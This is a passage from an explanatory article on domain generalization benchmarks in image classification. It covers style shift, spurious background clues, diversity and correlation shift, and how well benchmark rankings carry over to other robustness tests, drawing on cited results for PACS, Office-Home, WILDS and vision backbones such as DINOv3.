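DomainNet's Quickdraw domain, which consists of crude doodles from an online drawing game, may be an example of a style that is rare in pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP scores 66.0% on DomainNet's Sketch domain but only 12.7% on Quickdraw, though both have the same 345 classes. Teterwak and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the other domains lowers accuracy on Sketch to 59.3% but raises it on Quickdraw to 19.0%. Doodles are also harder to recognise, so rarity can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. But training on other styles can help more when a model has learned little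 about the test style in pretraining.

The training sets that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built allow a cleaner test of self-supervised features. Researchers could use DINOv2's method to pretrain one backbone on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large mixture that includes renditions, then compare linear probes on PACS. LAION-Natural has about two fifths as many images as DINOv2's training set, so it should be large enough for a meaningful comparison.

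## Does a high score predict robustness to other changes?

A high score only partly predicts robustness to other changes. Backbones that recognise drawings well usually also perform well on corrupted or unusual photographs. But a training method's rank on PACS or Office-Home does little to predict its rank on other datasets, and neither benchmark is designed to test performance when a familiar background appears with the wrong object.

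### Style, location, corruption and misleading clues

A style shift changes the medium but not the type of object, such as from a photograph of a horse to a drawing of one. A change of location keeps the medium but alters the scene. In Terra Incognita, for example, a classifier is trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras and tested on photographs from another. Corruption adds noise, blur or other damage to the same photograph.

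In the fourth change, a clue associated with the right class in training is associated with a wrong one in the test, which can be impossible to see from any single image. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand, from which a model may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. It also describes a real case in which many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Such a model could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

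### A classifier that passes the style test and fails the background test

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from dogs, which appear in equal numbers, using two clues. The animal's outline gives the right answer in 90% of the source images. The background does so in 95%, because most of the horses stand on grass and most of the dogs are indoors. The two clues are independent among the horses and among the dogs.

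A horse's outline makes "horse" 9 times as likely as "dog", while a living room makes "dog" 19 times as likely as "horse". The most accurate classifier for the source images therefore follows the background whenever the clues disagree. Here it is next to a classifier that uses only the outline, assuming that outlines are equally informative in every style:

| Test images | Both clues | Outline only |
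| --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs, usual backgrounds | 95% | 90% |
| Paintings and cartoons, usual backgrounds | 95% | 90% |
| Sketches on blank paper | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs with the backgrounds swapped | 5% | 90% |

In the last row, 95% of the horses are indoors and 95% of the dogs are on grass. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation never includes that row. Over the four styles, the background-reliant classifier averages 93.75% and the outline classifier 90%, so the background-reliant classifier would rank higher on the benchmark even though it fails badly on the last row.

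A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar result with shape and colour. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of training examples but only 2% of test examples. A classifier trained in the ordinary way (ERM) reached about 99% accuracy on the training examples and 14% on the test examples, while one that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

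A classifier can rely on a misleading feature even when an object's outline is a reliable cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that training by gradient descent can produce this reliance even in easy tasks, which a classifier could solve perfectly without the misleading feature.

Adding more styles won't necessarily help either. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests the effect of adding source domains on Colored MNIST. Adding one in which colour was a weaker but still helpful clue left accuracy on the reversed domain far below accuracy on the other domains. Adding one in which the clue was reversed removed most of the gap. For the horse classifier, woodcuts of horses in fields would help little, but a few photographs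 of horses in living rooms could help a lot.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide the features that don't determine the class into those that occur in only one of two environments and those that occur in both. If $p$ and $q$ are the training and test distributions, $\mathcal S$ is the first set of features and $\mathcal T$ the second, they define

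$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data has features found in only one of the two environments. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the link between shared features and labels changes from one environment to the other. Both lie between 0 and 1.

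In the horse example, the sketches have blank paper as the background, which never occurs in training, and the training images have grass or living rooms, which never occur in the sketches. For the background, the diversity shift is therefore 1 and the correlation shift is 0. When the backgrounds are swapped instead, grass and living rooms are as common as before, so the diversity shift is 0. But the probability that an image with grass shows a horse falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the correlation shift is 0.9.

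*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses this distinction, attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both a feature and the label. In the example, the hidden variable could be where the photographer was standing, since farms have both horses and grass.

Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities for real images by training a network to tell the environments apart, then estimating how densely each environment fills the network's feature space. By this measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, in a modified version of the face dataset CelebA, and in NICO, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs.

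The pairing of objects and backgrounds may vary across the styles in PACS despite the low estimate. A network can easily tell sketches from photographs, so most of the features fall in $\mathcal S$, leaving little overlap in which to measure a change in correlation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between the two quantities.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Ye and colleagues also compared 16 training methods on these datasets, using a ResNet-18 for every dataset except Colored MNIST. One of the methods, VREx, penalises differences in loss between the source domains. These are some of the results, in per cent.

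| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 29.9 | 87.2 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 28.6 | 85.9 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 30.0 | 86.3 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | 50.7 | 86.0 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 32.5 | 87.5 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 |
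| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 56.3 | 87.3 |

CORAL and MMD tie for first place on Office-Home, half a point above ERM, but both score 4.3 points below ERM on Terra Incognita. One plausible reason is that aligning the source domains forces together images of different species, since different cameras photograph different mixtures of animals. IRM doubles ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST but scores below ERM on CelebA, even though a misleading clue is the main difficulty in both datasets.

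Leaving out MLDG, which did far worse than the rest on all four datasets dominated by diversity shift, the rank correlations among the other 15 methods are as follows:

| | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.48 |
| Office-Home | – | −0.31 | −0.47 |

With 15 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. Even scores on the two style benchmarks barely correlate. Much of this must be because the methods perform so similarly. Fourteen of the 15 score between 62.7% and 63.8% on Office-Home, so noise largely determines their order.

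Ye and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats ERM under both kinds of shift. Their scoring exaggerates some differences because it gives a method a point for beating ERM by more than ERM's standard error, which rounded to 0.0 on PACS. SagNet earned its point there with a lead of 0.1. The conclusion still holds, since removing such points would only lower the specialised methods' scores.

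Results on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets that includes Camelyon17, are similar. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the main lesson of WILDS is that large gaps remain on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

Unsupervised adaptation has the same difficulty. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most existing methods generalised poorly on Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, and some did worse than ERM. Waterbirds pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and alignment methods such as DANN may simply match the backgrounds of the two domains. The paper's method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds but by only 6.6 on Colored MNIST. These experiments also used very few unlabelled target images, which puts methods that depend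 on them at a disadvantage.

### Do better backbones do better everywhere?

Differences between backbones are much larger than those between training methods, and they carry over better to other changes. *DINOv3* compares frozen backbones by training a linear probe on ImageNet's training photographs, choosing the probe's settings on the ImageNet validation set, and testing it on several altered versions of ImageNet.

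ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain deliberately difficult photographs. Those in ObjectNet show household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images and is scored by error, so lower is better. SigLIP 2 and PE are recent models that, like CLIP, learned from captions. Web-DINO is a self-supervised model of the same size as DINOv3.

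| Backbone | ImageNet | -R | -Sketch | -A | ObjectNet | -C (error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PE | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |

DINOv3 scores 10.0 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, 5.9 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 12.6 higher on ObjectNet, but only 1.1 higher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also has the lowest corruption error in the table. The images were 512 × 512 pixels for DINOv3 and 448 × 448 for DINOv2, so both networks processed 1,024 patches per image. Both sizes are larger than the usual 224 × 224.

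This DINOv3 model has 7 billion weights, several times as many as DINOv2, so some of the gain may come from size. But Web-DINO is the same size and scores below DINOv2 on every dataset except ObjectNet, which suggests that data and training matter more than size.

Across the nine backbones that learned from captions, from images alone or from other models, the rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and robustness to corruption is 0.74. A backbone's accuracy on sketches therefore helps predict how well it handles corrupted photographs, but not reliably. For example, SigLIP 2 scores 6.4 points higher than DINOv2 on sketches, but its corruption error is also 5.9 points higher.

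Models with similar accuracy on sketches can also differ on other kinds of images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained a copy of DINOv2, called Proteus, using only ImageNet pictures and DINOv2's features. The large versions scored about the same on ImageNet-Sketch, with 59.8% for the copy and 59.4% for the original. The copy did better on corrupted images, with an error of 29.9 against 31.4, but worse on ImageNet-A, with 68.7% accuracy against 71.4%.

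Unlike these test sets, the one in *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reverses a specific clue by adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation images. Models ranging from ResNet-50 to large pretrained ones had learned to associate watermarks with the class "carton". Their accuracy fell by 10.7% on average, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal this association, because a model that relies on it does well as long as watermarks and cartons keep appearing together.

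### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too. The relationship was nearly linear across network types, settings and training times. It held for several variants of ImageNet and for the WILDS datasets of satellite images and wildlife photographs, but was weaker for Camelyon17 and some kinds of image corruption.

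The line appears after a transformation of the accuracies. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, the condition is that some slope $a$ and small tolerance $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{source}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

for every model $f$. The transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. With $a=2$ and no error, a model with 97.7% accuracy on source images would have 84.1% on the test domain, and one with 99.4% would have 89.4%.

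This seems to support choosing models by validation on the source domains. It is also suspicious, because a model that relies on misleading clues should have higher source accuracy but lower test accuracy.

### Can such benchmarks detect spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because the test domains don't contain the kind of shift that would lower the accuracy of models relying on spurious features, which are clues that predict the class only under some conditions. They call such benchmarks misspecified for measuring robustness to these features.

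The basic requirement for a well-specified test can be written as

$$A_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{stable}})>A_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{all}}),$$

where $f_{\text{stable}}$ uses only features whose link to the class never changes and $f_{\text{all}}$ uses everything that helped in training. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes when this can happen: the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough in the test domain.

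The horse example shows how much the correlation must weaken for the test to expose reliance on the background. If the background agrees with the animal in a share $r$ of the test images, the classifier that uses both clues has accuracy $r$, because its prediction always follows the background. The outline classifier has 90% accuracy, so the test exposes the problem only if $r$ is below 0.90. In a test domain with $r=0.92$, the correlation is weaker than in the source images, but the classifier that uses both clues would still score higher.

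In the same example, the classifier with higher source accuracy (95% against 90%) also does better on paintings with the usual backgrounds, so the line rises. The line falls when the backgrounds are swapped, because that classifier then does much worse than the other one.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests around natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic, and warn against averaging results across datasets.

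### What the pattern looks like on PACS

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,804 models on PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons. Models that were more accurate on these three styles also tended to be more accurate on sketches, with a correlation of 0.81. They did not test Office-Home.

They then searched for sketches on which the trend reverses. Their program, OODSelect, records which images each model classifies correctly and looks for a subset on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. It selects the subset using some models and checks the correlation on others, so the result isn't specific to the models used in the search.

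| Dataset | Test images | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS (Sketch) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |

Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets aren't merely the hardest images. PACS has by far the smallest share of images in reversed subsets. But a subset covering 60% of the sketches had a correlation of about zero, so for many sketches, higher source accuracy doesn't predict higher accuracy.

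Nobody has identified what the 250 sketches have in common. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe the difference, the answers for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", an unlikely feature of line drawings. They acknowledge that these descriptions were unreliable. Without a recognisable common feature, it is unclear whether the reversal comes from spurious features or from something else that good models share.

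### Three replies to the misspecification argument

One reply is that a clue isn't spurious if it keeps working. On this view, if most horses stand on grass, a classifier should use the grass. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that an average can hide harm to particular groups. In their X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much the rare mistakes matter, which is far more in a hospital than in a photo library.

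Another reply, by Teney, Lin and colleagues, disputes that higher source accuracy goes with higher test accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* argues that earlier studies sampled too narrow a range of models. The team trained many linear classifiers on the same frozen features from Camelyon17 images, some with a loss that pushed them to use different features. Among these classifiers, higher test accuracy often came with lower source accuracy. The pattern was not visible when they plotted only the models trained without that loss, all after the same number of training rounds.

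They also reproduce an earlier plot for PACS, with Sketch as the source and Photo as the test domain. The points form a vertical line instead of a rising one because models with almost the same high source accuracy had very different accuracy on photographs. This needn't contradict the correlation of 0.81. The earlier study fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks, while the 2,804 models included some trained from scratch. Mixing weak and strong models can produce a rising trend even if source accuracy is a poor predictor of test accuracy among the strong ones. The vertical line also fits the earlier finding that PACS classifiers with equal source error can differ by about 20 points on the held-out style.

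The most important reply for PACS and Office-Home is that a benchmark can be badly specified for one clue and well specified for another. Sketches lack fur, so testing on them can reveal that a classifier has learned only fur, but not that it would follow a misleading background. A high score is evidence about the clues that the style shift removes, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' argument applies to the clues it leaves in place.

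### Does sketch accuracy measure a preference for shape?

Shape bias is the tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture disagree. Sketches have outlines but almost no surface texture, so accuracy on them doesn't measure this bias directly. The usual test uses pictures with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People tend to answer "cat", while ResNets trained with ImageNet's labels tend to answer "elephant".

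Sketches remove the texture without putting a misleading one in its place. Suppose texture, like the background in the horse example, is right 95% of the time and the outline 90%. The classifier would recognise 90% of sketches and still follow the texture in every picture where texture and outline conflict. High sketch accuracy therefore shows that a network can use shape, but not that it will use shape over texture when the two conflict.

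For self-supervised models, the results on ImageNet-Sketch point to the pretraining data at least as much as to shape. These linear-probe results come from Oquab and colleagues, with images of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C (error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE, huge | ImageNet | 21.9 | 61.4 |
| DINO, base | ImageNet | 25.5 | 56.6 |
| iBOT, large | ImageNet-22k | 38.5 | 43.9 |
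| DINOv2, small | 142 million images | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| OpenCLIP, giant | 2 billion captioned images | 66.4 | 45.3 |

MAE and DINO, which were trained without labels, recognise only about a quarter of the sketches or fewer, so self-supervised training alone doesn't produce features that work well on line drawings. OpenCLIP beats iBOT by 28 points on sketches but is slightly worse on corrupted images. Having seen many drawings in pretraining explains this pattern better than a general preference for shape, which should also give OpenCLIP some advantage under noise, since noise disturbs fine texture more than outlines. This is only indirect evidence, because the models also differ in size and training method.

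Discouraging a network from using texture hasn't helped much either. SagNet, which was designed to do this, scored 81.6% on PACS in Ye and colleagues' experiments, compared with 81.5% for ERM, and scored slightly below ERM on Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

### Limits inside the datasets

PACS is an easy test of recognition once a model can handle drawings at all. A long neck is enough to identify a giraffe and a trunk to identify an elephant, and only four of the seven classes are animals that could be confused with one another. With a linear probe, the base-sized DINOv2 classified 87.3% of PACS sketches correctly, but only 50.5% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, which has a thousand classes. The PACS probe was also trained on paintings and cartoons, so the number of classes doesn't explain the whole difference.

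The sketches in PACS usually show one object on a blank background, with no misleading scenery. Office-Home has more varied backgrounds, particularly in its Real-World photographs, but its makers did not deliberately pair objects with the wrong surroundings in any domain.

Wrong labels affect Office-Home more than PACS. Teterwak and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that poorly aligned images make up roughly 9% of Office-Home. If 12% of those images have wrong labels, as in their sample, they add about one percentage point of label errors to the whole dataset, which is as large as many of the differences between methods.

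PACS and Office-Home also have only four domains each. *NICO++* (2023), which introduced a larger benchmark, describes leave-one-domain-out evaluation as a compromise researchers adopted because they had so few domains.

The best scores on PACS leave little room to measure progress. In Kritikos and colleagues' comparison, the best two methods on Photo differ by 0.3 points. At 99% accuracy, the standard error from the number of images alone is almost as large, at about 0.24 points. A perfect classifier would beat zero-shot CLIP's average on PACS by only three points.
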